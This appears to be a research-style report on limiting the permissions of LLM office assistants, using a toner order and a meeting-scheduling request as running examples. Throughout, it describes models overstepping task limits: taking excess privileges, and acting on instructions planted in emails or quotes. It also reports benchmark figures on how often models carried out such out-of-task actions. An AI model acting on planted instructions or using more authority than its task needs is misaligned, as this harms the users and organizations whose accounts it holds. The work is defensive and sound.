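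A broad token also lets an assistant use new tools without new permission. When Google added tools for sending mail, tokens issued earlier for drafting already covered sending. Google promotes automatic improvements as an advantage for assistants that look up the list of tools as they run. An assistant approved in October to write drafts may therefore be able to send them in December without another consent screen. Google reduces this risk without narrowing the token. Its servers ask the user to approve sensitive actions, including sending mail, and for assistants that cannot display such requests, it offers a second address for each of the two servers with a reduced set of tools.

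The Gmail server entered developer preview on April 22, according to Google's *Gmail API release notes*, but in early December it was unclear whether every developer could use its sending tools. On November 26, Al Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, reported that Google's quota page reserved sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts for partners. The next day, Kowalski (2026), in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations*, reported new operations, including sending, replying and forwarding. By November 29, Google's setup guide listed the sending, replying, forwarding and draft-editing tools without mentioning partners.

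Google may have lifted the restriction, or the guide may list tools that some developers still cannot use. A developer can find out by trying to send a test message. If the restriction remains, the same scopes allow different actions depending on who built the assistant. Al Smith points out that Anthropic's connector for Google Workspace advertises sending, replying and forwarding, while an independent developer's assistant with the same scopes could only save drafts. The worker could not tell this difference from the scopes alone.

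Google's *MCP Tools Reference* says that the tool for creating drafts does not yet support attachments, so the assistant would have to paste the agenda into the message or include a link. According to Al Smith, the Drive server cannot share files, so a link would work only if Ariel already had access. A frustrated developer might connect a second, broader tool to attach one file. Google's terms will require AI agents to use Google's own servers from February 2027, which should discourage that workaround, at least for Google's services.

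The servers do little to limit how long access lasts. Google's access tokens expire after an hour, which is long enough for the toner request. But the Gmail guide tells developers to request a refresh token so that users don't have to sign in every hour, and the grant then outlasts the task.

### Purchase orders

Purchasing systems have no common set of scopes, but many distinguish a requisition, which is an internal request to buy something, from the purchase order that goes to the supplier. An assistant that can create only requisitions can fill in the item, quantity and price, but someone else has to turn the request into an order. A drafts-only scope would limit an email assistant in the same way, but Gmail combines permission to draft with permission to send.

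SAP's purchasing software, which many large companies use, also has separate authorizations for creating an order and releasing it. The standard authorizations for creating orders limit an employee by document type, plant, purchasing organization and purchasing group, but not by supplier or amount.

Those limits are set elsewhere in the system. Release rules can hold an order for approval depending on its value, and a separate setting can restrict an item to approved sources. These rules apply no matter who created the order, so a company can use them without giving the assistant a special permission. But a rule written for employees may be too loose for an assistant. If orders under $500 need no release, an assistant that can create orders can make purchases below that amount without approval, and the system won't enforce the $400 limit in the worker's request.

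An assistant's permissions also depend on which account it uses. Microsoft's Business Central, a system for smaller companies, lets an administrator set the largest purchase that each user may approve. A company could give the assistant its own account with a $400 limit. If the assistant signs in as a worker instead, it gets that worker's limit, which might be $5,000.

Even a $400 limit on each order would let the assistant split a $700 purchase into two orders of $350. To prevent this, the system would need to add up spending over some period.

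### Assistants that use a logged-in browser

When a service has no suitable programming interface, or the company has not paid for one, an assistant can operate the website by reading the screen, clicking and typing. If it does this in the worker's own browser, it usually needs no token. When the worker logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session, and treats later requests carrying that cookie as the worker's.

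The assistant can therefore do whatever the worker can do on the site. In Gmail, this includes deleting messages permanently and changing the mail settings, even if the worker only wanted to send Ariel an agenda. In the purchasing system, it includes approving orders if the worker is a manager. The worker may also be logged in to a bank and the payroll system in other tabs. No consent screen lists any of this, and the site's records may not show whether the assistant or the worker clicked.

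Browser makers and AI companies responded with limits on which sites an assistant may use. Anthropic's extension for Google's Chrome browser, previewed in August 2025, let users allow or block the assistant on particular sites and asked before high-risk actions such as purchases. OpenAI's Atlas browser, released that October, let users run its agent without their logged-in sessions. In December 2025, Google described a design for Chrome that separates the sites an agent may read from those where it may also click and type.

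These limits would keep an assistant that is ordering toner off the bank's website. They are much coarser than scopes within a site, because permission to act on Gmail's website covers reading, sending and deleting. The browser or extension also has to enforce them, since the site receives only an ordinary logged-in request. A company that must let the assistant work through a browser can give it a separate account with fewer rights. The purchasing system would then reject any approval that account isn't allowed to give, whatever the assistant clicked.

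### How much access connected apps request

An assistant can have excess permissions because a service offers only coarse ones or because the developer requests more than the assistant needs. The second problem predates LLM assistants. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) examined apps that connect to cloud storage and found that many were over-privileged, meaning that they required more permissions than they needed to function.

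Longo and colleagues looked for something similar in Microsoft 365. They found more than 8,000 connected apps but could obtain both a usable description and a list of permissions for only 1,069, because the stores often did not disclose permissions and automated attempts to install the apps usually failed. The 1,069 are therefore not a random sample, and only some of them use AI.

The apps requested between 1 and 32 permissions each, but this count is a poor measure of authority because permissions differ so much in breadth. The variation among similar apps is more informative. Almost 40% of the AI translation apps requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20. About a fifth of the AI meeting assistants requested more than 10.

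To find unusual requests, Longo and colleagues sorted the apps into 24 topics based on their descriptions. They then used three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions differed from those of others in the same topic. All three methods flagged 139 apps, or 13%. This figure doesn't estimate how many apps are over-privileged, because an app could also stand out by asking for too little or by using a rare but narrow permission.

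Vacation Tracker, which manages employees' time off, requested 13 permissions. One let it read and change every employee's calendar, and another let it change mailbox settings. Officely, a tool for booking desks, could delete any chat message in the organization. The project management service monday.com requested permission to change how every user proves their identity when signing in. Longo and colleagues judged these requests from the apps' descriptions and did not observe how the apps used the permissions, so some may have had a legitimate use that the descriptions left out.

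The researchers inspected eight flagged apps by hand and reported that the unusual permissions seemed excessive or hard to justify in six. But their notes on the individual apps describe excessive access in only four, too little access in one, and permissions that fit the app's purpose in the other three. The sample is too small to infer much about the whole market from this difference, but it is a reason not to treat a flag as proof of excessive access.

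They also used a language model, GPT-5.2, to compare the permissions of the most and least unusual apps with the apps' descriptions. Among the most unusual apps, it most often labeled the permissions as reasonable for the app but risky. Mindomo, a tool for diagramming ideas, had a plausible reason to save files, but its permission covered every file in the organization. Developers in such cases may have requested more than they needed or found no narrower permission that worked.

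Comparing an app's permissions with those of similar apps can miss excessive requests that are common to the whole category. HubSpot and Applauz, both described as notification tools, requested access to read Teams conversations. The statistical methods ranked them among the least unusual apps because many other notification tools requested the same access. An administrator reviewing an assistant could make the same mistake by asking only whether its permissions are typical for assistants.

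The methods also flagged some apps whose developers had been careful. Brochesia, which helps on-site workers solve technical problems, requested only permissions limited to the team that installed it. All three methods flagged Brochesia because so few apps used permissions of this kind.

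## Permissions cut to a single task

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that an assistant's permissions should come from its task. Under task-scoped authorization, the assistant may perform only the operations that one stated task requires, and the permission ends with the task. Vendors could also reduce excess permissions by adding narrower scopes, but the paper argues that this would never be enough.

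### Why narrower scopes may not be enough

A scope authorizes a kind of operation, such as ordering goods, while a task calls for particular operations, such as ordering toner for $360 from one supplier. An assistant that holds the scope can therefore do more than the task requires, even when the task is clear. In one example, a user wants to send $100 to Bob, but the bank can only check whether the assistant may make transfers.

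Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why finer scopes would not close the gap:

- The details multiply. A purchasing system with 1,000 items, 200 suppliers and 50 price bands, for example, would need ten million scopes to cover every combination.
- Amounts vary continuously, so a vendor has to divide them into ranges, and a scope for orders under $500 does not fit a limit of $400.
- Some values depend on what happens during the task. Nobody can write a scope in advance for paying "a quarter of my Citi balance".

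OAuth does not force services to authorize an operation without specifying what it applies to. Google's `drive.file` scope, for example, already depends on which files the worker chooses. The points about combinations and ranges are convincing against a fixed list of scopes, but they do not rule out a permission with blanks for the item, supplier and maximum price that someone fills in for each task.

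The argument about values that emerge during the task is weaker for the toner than for the bank balance, because the worker set a limit in advance without knowing that the price would be $360. Permission to order toner once, from the usual supplier, for under $400 would prevent most of the possible harm, but it would still let the assistant pay $399 when the quote was $360. Sharma and colleagues would count that as a failure, because they distinguish what a user authorizes for one task from a company's standing rules, which systems such as Progent enforce. A rule that caps payments at $500 does not entitle an assistant to pay $499 when the user said $100. In the toner case, though, the company would lose less than $40. The argument is strongest when the task gives a formula but no limit.

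### Computing the scopes a plan needs

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, accept the scopes that services offer and calculate which ones to grant. Their system stands between the assistant and the services, and works as follows:

1. It reads each service's documentation to find out which requests each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, it ranks the first above the second.
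2. The assistant submits a plan that lists the tool calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. It minimizes Σ cost(v) · x(v), where x(v) is 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if it does not. The cost of a scope is the number of requests it allows. Scopes that the worker has already granted count as chosen.
4. If the plan needs anything further, the worker can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse.
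5. The system checks every tool call against the granted scopes and only then attaches the real credentials, which the assistant never holds.

The solver is necessary because choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access overall than necessary. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 requests can be authorized in more than one way.

The result depends heavily on the cost function. In the invented office service discussed earlier, "Manage calendar" allows three requests and "Send mail" allows one, for a total cost of 4. "Scheduling" also has a cost of 4, so the solver could return either choice, although one risks a wiped calendar and the other leaked mail. Xu notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its optimum is unique. Developers can substitute another cost function, and it seems they should here.

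Counting requests also ignores which data each request can reach. Google has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events in general. MiniScope ranks the public one as broader because it works with more kinds of request. A company worried about leaks would probably rank them the other way around.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on requests that a language model had written for ten real services, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. They also asked language models to choose the permissions directly. Commercial models found the optimal set 70 to 83% of the time, and open models 20 to 34%. The solver also found six connectors in real use with more permissions than they needed.

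MiniScope protects the worker when an attack requires a new scope. Suppose an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. If the assistant adds the deletion to its plan, the worker sees a request for permission to delete mail and can refuse. But Zhu and colleagues don't guarantee protection against other calls that the same scope allows, or against the same call with different details. Once the assistant has permission to order toner for $360, MiniScope would also let it order $4,000 worth. The solver finds the minimum permissions for the assistant's plan, which may be more than the worker's task needs.

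### Putting the supplier and the amount into the permission

OAuth has had a way to express such details since 2023. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a field called `authorization_details`, in which software can describe the permission it wants. In the main example, the software requests permission to pay €123.50 to Merchant A and gives the merchant's account number. The authorization server shows the user these details and, if the user agrees, issues a token associated with them. The payment service then helps enforce them.

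A request for the toner could look like this, if the purchasing system defined the fields:

```
{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "item": "toner",
  "supplier": "(the usual supplier's account number)",
  "maximumAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "399.99"}
}
```

This would let the purchasing system itself block a $4,000 order or an order from a stranger. The system would also need a field for the number of uses to prevent repeat orders.

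If an object lists two actions and two kinds of data, the permission covers all four combinations. A request to create and cancel orders for toner and paper would let the assistant cancel a paper order, even if the developer wanted it to cancel only toner orders. The developer can avoid this by sending a separate object for each item.

Sharma and colleagues object that every value must be fixed when the user consents, so a task with several steps needs approval for each call. This seems overstated, because a service can define a field for a maximum, as above, and software can put several objects into one request. The worker could approve the meeting, the email to Ariel and the toner on a single screen. The objection does hold for values that the assistant has to compute from another service's response.

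Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to tell whether one request is for more access than another, because each service gives the fields its own meaning. For example, write access includes read access in some services but not in others. These requests, like scopes, are therefore hard to rank. Software also has no standard way to find out which details a server accepts. Zehavi (2026) proposes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that servers publish this information and explain what was missing when they reject a request. This would help assistants more than most software, since they often connect to services their developers never studied.

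### Deriving the expected call from the task

Sharma and colleagues propose a scheme, PAuth, in which each service works out for itself which calls the task implies. For the toner order, suppose the supplier runs a price service that supports PAuth, and the worker types: "Order one pack of toner from our supplier at its listed price, if that is under $400."

1. The worker's software signs the text, so the assistant cannot change it, and every service involved receives a copy.
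2. The purchasing service uses its own language model to translate the text into a short program. The program may contain little more than tool calls, conditions and simple arithmetic.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the order. Sharma and colleagues call this part a slice, after a technique for analyzing programs.
4. The assistant asks the supplier's service for the price. The service returns 360 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and the call that produced it.
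5. The assistant places the order and attaches the envelope. The purchasing service checks the signature and compares the order with its slice.

In simplified form, the purchasing service's slice would be:

```
let price = Supplier.getPrice("toner")
assert price < 400
Purchasing.order("our supplier", "toner", 1, price)
```

The table shows how the service would treat several orders.

| Order the assistant attempts | Price in the envelope | Result |
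|---|---|---|
| One pack for $360 | $360 | The order goes through without a prompt |
| One pack for $399 | $360 | The worker gets a prompt, because the amounts differ |
| Ten packs for $3,600 | $360 | The worker gets a prompt, because the quantity and amount differ |
| One pack for $420 | $420 | The worker gets a prompt, because the price is not under $400 |
| One pack for $360 | $360, with a forged signature | The service drops the call |

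PAuth's security holds even if the assistant is following a planted instruction or running malicious code. It relies on the screen where the worker enters the task, the encrypted connections, each service's language model and data about its own business, and the worker's careful review of the task before submitting it. The purchasing service's model reads only the task and the tool descriptions, so a planted instruction in an email cannot reach it.

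That model could still mistranslate the task. Sharma and colleagues expect most mistakes to cause unnecessary prompts, because a wrong rule will rarely match a harmful call. This is plausible for random errors, but less reassuring if the assistant and the service misread the task in the same way. If both took "reorder toner" to mean ten packs, as in the last order, the order would go through. Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

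A quote that arrives by email, as in the original toner request, is harder to handle. A model has to extract the price from ordinary prose, and PAuth treats a model's output as unpredictable, so no actual number can match the slice. The worker would get a prompt about the $360 order. The assistant could instead read the quote first, put "$360" into the task and ask the worker to confirm the new wording, but the worker would still have to check the number.

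#### How PAuth performed

The benchmark contains 100 legitimate tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel, office work and shopping. After running each task, the researchers tried altered calls, 634 in total, that changed a detail such as the recipient, used a tool the task did not require, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without prompting the user and blocked all 634 altered calls, meaning it would ask the user for permission.

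If the translation is right, the service will almost certainly reject the altered calls, because it accepts only calls that match its slice. Translation is harder, and the researchers acknowledge that their tasks were favorable because they had rewritten some to supply missing details. For example, "add her to the necessary channels" became an instruction that named two channels. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a prompt.

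Even so, PAuth could save users a lot of checking. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three tool calls, and 26 needed at least five. A user who approved every call would have to inspect intermediate values they had never mentioned, such as an account balance.

PAuth also reveals the text of the task to the services that enforce it. In the toner case, the supplier would learn that the worker is willing to pay up to $400, which buyers normally don't want to disclose. The worker could avoid this by asking for the price in a separate task.

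### Permissions that change with each step

An assistant handling the toner request does not need permission to place an order while it is still reading the quote. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) recommend that a model first write a complete plan, which a separate component then carries out with access only to the tool for the current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the component cannot send email during the calculation.

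A planted instruction in the quote could not then trigger an immediate order or add a new step to the plan. It could still corrupt the data passed to a later step, for example by making the assistant order ten packs instead of one. Fixed plans are also rigid. If the supplier had run out of toner, the assistant would have to write a new plan after reading text from outsiders.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, make access to risky tools depend on established facts instead of a position in the plan. Their system hides `send_email` until a trusted step has set a fact called `recipient_confirmed`. They gave seven models 80 tasks, each with three versions of a planted instruction. When the system offered whichever tool came next on the shortest route to the goal, every model made the planted call in 25% of trials. With the extra condition, no model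 made it. But the researchers built exactly 25% of the tasks with a dangerous shortcut, so the uniform result reflects the benchmark's design more than the models' behavior.

The system does not check what the assistant does with a tool once it becomes available, so after the worker confirms Ariel's address, the assistant could still email someone else. The protection also fails if text from an email can set the "confirmed" fact. When the researchers gave too little weight to avoiding risky tools, the system withheld a necessary tool in half of the tasks that required one.

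Hiding a tool does not narrow the access token, so both approaches depend on software that rejects any call to a hidden tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building assistants and found that they control which tools exist but do not authorize each call by default.

### Leased authority with a rising price

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a way to let permissions grow and shrink during a task. The assistant starts with a small baseline and can temporarily borrow more permissions, up to a maximum its owner has set. In the paper's example, borrowed read permissions last up to 60 minutes and write permissions up to 20. Borrowed permissions use up a budget every minute the assistant holds them. The budget refills slowly, and if it reaches zero, the system withdraws everything above the baseline.

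The price depends partly on how powerful the permission is. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The system multiplies the total weight by

s = 1/(1 − φ),

where φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. The paper's main example is a rule against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing things or communicating outside. With three properties in the combination, φ is the number the session has acquired, divided by three. (A further multiplier, left out here, raises the price of repeated requests.)

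| Risky properties | φ | s | Price per minute of a permission to write | In the toner request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 | The task has just begun |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | The assistant has read the supplier's website |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 | 9 | It has also opened the worker's mailbox |
| Three | 1 | No finite value | Not for sale | It asks to place the order |

The higher multiplier applies to every permission the assistant has borrowed, so the total charge rises as the session approaches the forbidden combination. The properties stay with the session after the permissions expire, because the model may still have the text it read. The assistant therefore cannot give up its mailbox access and then send out what it found there.

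Applied strictly, the rule would block the toner order, because the assistant has to read an outsider's message in a private mailbox and then change something in the purchasing system. The paper acknowledges that the limit can prevent legitimate work and suggests either an exception that the owner approves for each use or a trusted step that passes cleaned-up information to a separate session. For the toner, that step could pass on only the price. An office assistant would need such exceptions often, since reading mail and acting on it is much of its job.

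The scheme sets prices by the resource and the kind of operation and ignores other details, so permission to order toner costs the same whether the assistant spends $360 or $4,000. The proposal is also untested, and nobody knows whether real models would respond to the prices. The paper includes a short simulation in which a coding assistant spends 93 units borrowing permission to read and later to write. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units, but the parameters were chosen for illustration.

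Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in a companion experiment, reported in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They tested eight models on 544 tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any one of the six was enough to complete it. The ordinary tools failed on the first call and worked on the second. The researchers labelled each tool with how powerful it was but did not enforce any limits.

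With the labels, Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, turned to a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 19.1% of tasks, down from 38.4%. But the labels mostly delayed its use of powerful tools, and the share of tasks it completed without any rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When the researchers also told it to use the least privilege and to retry at the same level, the share rose to 51.1%. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, did not help any of the eight models. Displaying a price may therefore be worthwhile, since it is easy to do, but a company would still need to enforce its limits.

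### The same compromise under broad and narrow credentials

The benefit of narrow permissions is hard to measure because a model may behave differently each time it runs. An assistant with narrow permissions might do less harm only because it happened to ignore the planted instruction. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoids this problem by recording one request from the model and replaying it under different credentials.

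The study used 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each, a model fetched content that contained a planted instruction and then chose its next action. Hagverdiyev submitted that exact action under four conditions. In one, the credential had no limit on actions or resources. The other three limited the assistant to the actions and resources that the task required, and two of these added a safeguard, either proof that the sender was the token's rightful holder or a separate program to make the decision. Hagverdiyev reset the system to an equivalent state before each replay. Five small models each ran every scenario ten times.

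| Model | Valid decisions after reading the planted text | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad credential | Carried out with any of the narrow credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

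The narrow credentials did not make the models harder to trick. The models attempted 2,054 actions outside their tasks, and the credentials determined whether the services carried them out. Of those attempts, 405 failed even with the broad credential, so the fair comparison is 1,649 harmful actions with the broad credential against none with the narrow ones.

Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should produce zero. The more useful finding may be that the narrow credentials denied none of the 2,463 permitted requests the models made after reading the planted text. Larger models might choose fewer harmful actions, but that would not affect how a service responds to a given request.

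The limits covered actions and resources but not amounts or repetition. In an earlier pilot, an assistant with a narrow credential paid the same legitimate bill twice, and an assistant could likewise order the toner twice.

Hagverdiyev also tried six tasks from AgentDojo, an established test of assistants under attack. The test flagged a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with narrow ones. The model completed only five of the runs with broad permissions and six with narrow ones, so they add little evidence about whether narrow permissions interfere with useful work.

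### What task-scoped permissions cost

Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a least-privilege mechanism by its false denials, its burden on users and the delay it adds, as well as by the attacks it stops. They note that the field has no agreed criteria. The available figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but they suggest which of these drawbacks matter most.

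False denials seem to depend mainly on who writes the permission. Hagverdiyev's credentials denied nothing legitimate, but a researcher had specified in advance what each task needed. When PAuth derived the permissions from the original wording, 29 of 100 legitimate tasks led to a prompt. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use with MiniScope, the rate of confirmation prompts ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. A worker who sees that many prompts may well choose "always allow", which makes the permission outlast the task.

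The added delay is too small for an office worker to notice. MiniScope increased running time by at most 7%. In Hagverdiyev's local tests, the median request took about 2 milliseconds with either the broad or the basic narrow credential, and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate program made the decision.

PAuth requires more of the services, because each one has to interpret the task with a language model. In the tests, the translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, which is trivial next to a $360 order even though each service pays separately. Persuading a purchasing vendor and a toner supplier to install and maintain such a system is likely to be much harder. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organization could instead run a trusted program that checks the calls and passes them on as ordinary OAuth requests. The services would not have to change, but this program would hold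 the broad tokens, so the protection would depend on how secure the program is.

Standing tasks are a problem for all of these schemes. "Keep us stocked with toner" has no clear end, so a permission that lasts as long as the task might never expire. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping privileges to a minimum for as long as they are held. The assistant could place a properly authorized order every month and still hold the permission long after the company stopped using printers.

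Under the elastic scheme, the system suggests adding a permission to the baseline if the assistant has borrowed it in enough of its recent tasks, and removing a baseline permission that goes unused. The owner has to decide in both cases, because frequent use shows that the assistant needs a permission but not that it is safe to hold permanently. For the toner, the worker could also limit the standing task to one order a month, each under $400, until the end of the year.

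## Who decides what the task needs

Every scheme that limits permissions by task starts from a statement of what the task requires. Hagverdiyev wrote that statement for each test scenario, and MiniScope takes it from the assistant's own plan. In an office, someone or something has to supply it for every new request. Whoever installed a payroll program in 1975 could work out once which files it needed, but an assistant has no such fixed purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that someone has to predict its permissions from each task's description, which is difficult because people leave so much out of their descriptions.

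### What three phrases could mean

The office worker's request contains three phrases that a new colleague might well ask about. Each has several plausible meanings that require different permissions.

| Phrase | Possible meaning | Permissions it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "our usual supplier" | The company that filled the last toner order | Read past orders; order from that company |
| "our usual supplier" | The company on the purchasing department's approved list | Read the list; order from that company |
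| "our usual supplier" | The company that emailed the latest quote | Read the worker's mail; order from the sender |
| "next week" | Any hour that week when both people are free | See free times; create one event |
| "next week" | That week, even if another meeting has to move | Change existing events as well |
| "email her the agenda" | Send the file called "Agenda" | Read one document; send one message to Ariel |
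| "email her the agenda" | Send the agenda from an earlier email | Search the mailbox; send one message to Ariel |
| "email her the agenda" | Write an agenda and send it | Read notes from the last review; send one message to Ariel |

Choosing one meaning for each phrase gives 18 versions of the job (3 × 2 × 3), and each version is a separate task T with its own minimal grants. A company could avoid asking the worker which version they meant by granting everything that any version needs. That would always be sufficient, but it would be more than each version needs. The assistant could search the mailbox and move meetings even if the worker only wanted it to send a file. Granting only what all the versions have in common could be too little. If the three descriptions of the supplier fit three different companies, the assistant could not order from any of them.

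Some ambiguities in a request don't affect which of today's permissions the assistant needs. On a Sunday, "next week" could mean the week that starts tomorrow or the one after. The assistant may pick the wrong week, but Google's calendar scopes cover every date, so both meanings need the same scope. If a narrower permission covered only certain dates, the same misunderstanding could make the request fail.

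An outsider can also influence some meanings of "the usual supplier" more easily than others. The company controls its order history and its list of approved suppliers. But if the phrase means whoever sent the latest quote, anyone could become the usual supplier by emailing one.

The assistant can often find out what a task needs by checking existing records. If one supplier has filled every toner order for three years, the assistant can find that supplier in the order history. Reading the history also requires permission, so the company might grant permissions in two stages, first to read the order history and then to order from that supplier. This works less well for the agenda, because the assistant may find out that it did not need most of the worker's files and mail only after searching them.

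Even when a request is clear, the task can grow during the work. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an assistant summarizing an entry in a project tracker finds that it depends on another entry, so it summarizes both to give a complete answer. The user would probably be pleased, but a permission limited to the first entry would have prevented the second summary.

### Asking the worker, or deciding in advance

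The worker knows best what the request meant. Most workers would be poor judges of which scopes it needs, but they do not have to choose them, because the assistant can ask, "Do you mean the company that filled the last four toner orders?" and ordinary software can turn the answer into a permission for that supplier. In tests of PAuth, filling in missing details prevented many unnecessary prompts.

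Asking the worker helps only if the assistant notices that a phrase is ambiguous. If it finds a file called "Agenda" and does not realize it is from last year's review, it will not ask. Workers also do not always know the answer, for example if the purchasing department changed suppliers last month.

An administrator can instead decide in advance what assistants may do, whatever anyone asks of them. This works best when the job repeats. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five agents that do accounting at the company behind Grok Bot, a product that runs always-on AI agents. Each agent is responsible for a single process. One checks contracts and opens or closes customer accounts, and another generates invoices. An administrator could list the permissions that an invoicing agent needs, much as someone in 1975 could for a payroll program.

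A general office assistant is harder to plan for. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed, handwritten policies soon become inadequate because an assistant's plans change with new facts and clarifications. The policy would also have to allow for every request that anyone in the office might reasonably make. A rule that lets assistants place orders under $400 with approved suppliers would permit the toner order, but it would also permit one when nobody had asked for toner. A fixed policy is therefore more useful as an upper limit than as a statement of what one task needs. A policy enforced by software has the advantage of not depending on how a model interprets a sentence.

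### A policy written by another model

A company could also have a separate model write a policy for each request, stating what the task requires. The model reads the request, and perhaps some information that the company trusts, before the assistant opens any mail or files. Ordinary software then enforces the policy. As with PAuth, an instruction planted in the supplier's quote cannot reach the policy-writing model. Parkinson and colleagues note that Conseca, by Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, is one of the systems that generate a policy for each task.

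Keeping the model away from outside text also keeps it from getting information it needs. It cannot check the mailbox to see who sent the quote, so it has to guess, get the name from the worker, or write a rule with a placeholder, such as "the company that filled the last toner order", which trusted software fills in later.

Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea, called a tool filter. Before starting work, a model selects the smallest set of tools the task requires, and the software removes the rest. They ran the filter with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and also tested their own proposal, AgentSandbox. The table averages the results over AgentDojo's four kinds of work.

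| Defense | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 44.4% |
| Tool filter | 71.2% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 4.3% |

The filter stopped most attacks, but the share of completed tasks fell by almost 13 percentage points. Presumably the model sometimes left out a tool that it later needed. In the toner request, a model that expected the agenda to be a file might leave out the mail search tool, and the assistant couldn't find the agenda if it was in an email. Zhang and colleagues blame the drop on the filter's coarseness, since it removes whole tools and cannot block only their harmful uses.

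AgentSandbox creates a temporary agent for each task and discards it afterwards. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. A "data minimizer" between the two passes on only the information the task needs, and further filters check the messages going in and out. The system stores its data-sharing rules as instructions to its models and revises them over repeated runs, so nobody has to write them all by hand. The revisions are guided by a score that balances finishing the task against protecting private information.

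On average, AgentSandbox reduced the share of completed tasks by less than two percentage points. In the Workspace group, which is closest to an office assistant's job, the share fell from 77.5% to 70.0%, a difference of only three tasks out of 40. Learning from repeated runs should work better for common tasks than for requests nobody has made before. The data minimizer controls what the temporary agent knows but not how much it may spend, so the company would still need a separate limit on the toner order.

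These figures measure finished tasks and successful attacks, not whether the policy matched what the user would have allowed. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of models with the MiniScope solver does not measure this either, because the solver works from the assistant's plan, and the assistant may have misread the request.

Follow-up requests are also a problem. If the worker adds, "Actually, invite Sam too," a model that reads the whole conversation to update the policy will also read the supplier's text. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the conversation and predicting the policy again, which they judge secure but potentially less useful because the assistant forgets what it has learned. They recommend writing policies in a language suited to formal reasoning, so that one could work out how each new policy changes the assistant's total privileges.

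### What assistants choose for themselves

If nobody else sets a policy for the task, the assistant decides how much of its granted power to use. It is well informed, since it has read the quote and searched for the agenda, but it has also read whatever outsiders wrote.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, tested how ten models make such choices when working with email, online shopping and files. The test uses "skills", written guides for models on how to do one kind of job and what limits apply. In the first part, a model reads a request and short descriptions of 20 skills, then picks one skill. Each skill has a privilege level from 0 to 4, which the model does not see. The correct answer is the lowest-privilege skill that can do the job. The prompt does not mention least privilege.

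The table shows how often each model failed, usually by picking a more powerful skill than the request needed.

| Model | Clear request | Wording suggests a wider scope | Verb has several meanings | Wording suggests full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 84.0% | 53.3% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 87.3% | 61.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% | 84.7% | 51.9% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3% | 77.3% | 33.3% | 19.2% |
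| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 81.3% | 42.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 82.7% | 41.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 83.3% | 43.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 7.5% | 80.0% | 38.6% | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.2% | 80.0% | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.0% | 75.3% | 51.4% | 33.3% |

Li and colleagues interpret this as a lack of restraint. That is probably part of the explanation, but when the wording suggests a wider scope, the wider reading may be reasonable. An employee whose manager says "sort out my calendar for next week" might well move some meetings. The researchers decided which answer was correct, so the high figures partly measure disagreement about what the words authorize. The figures should still worry a company, because the models tended to choose more power when the wording left room for doubt.

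Models released since May 2026 may do better, but the table gives little reason to assume so. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on all four kinds of wording. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on two of them and worse on the other two.

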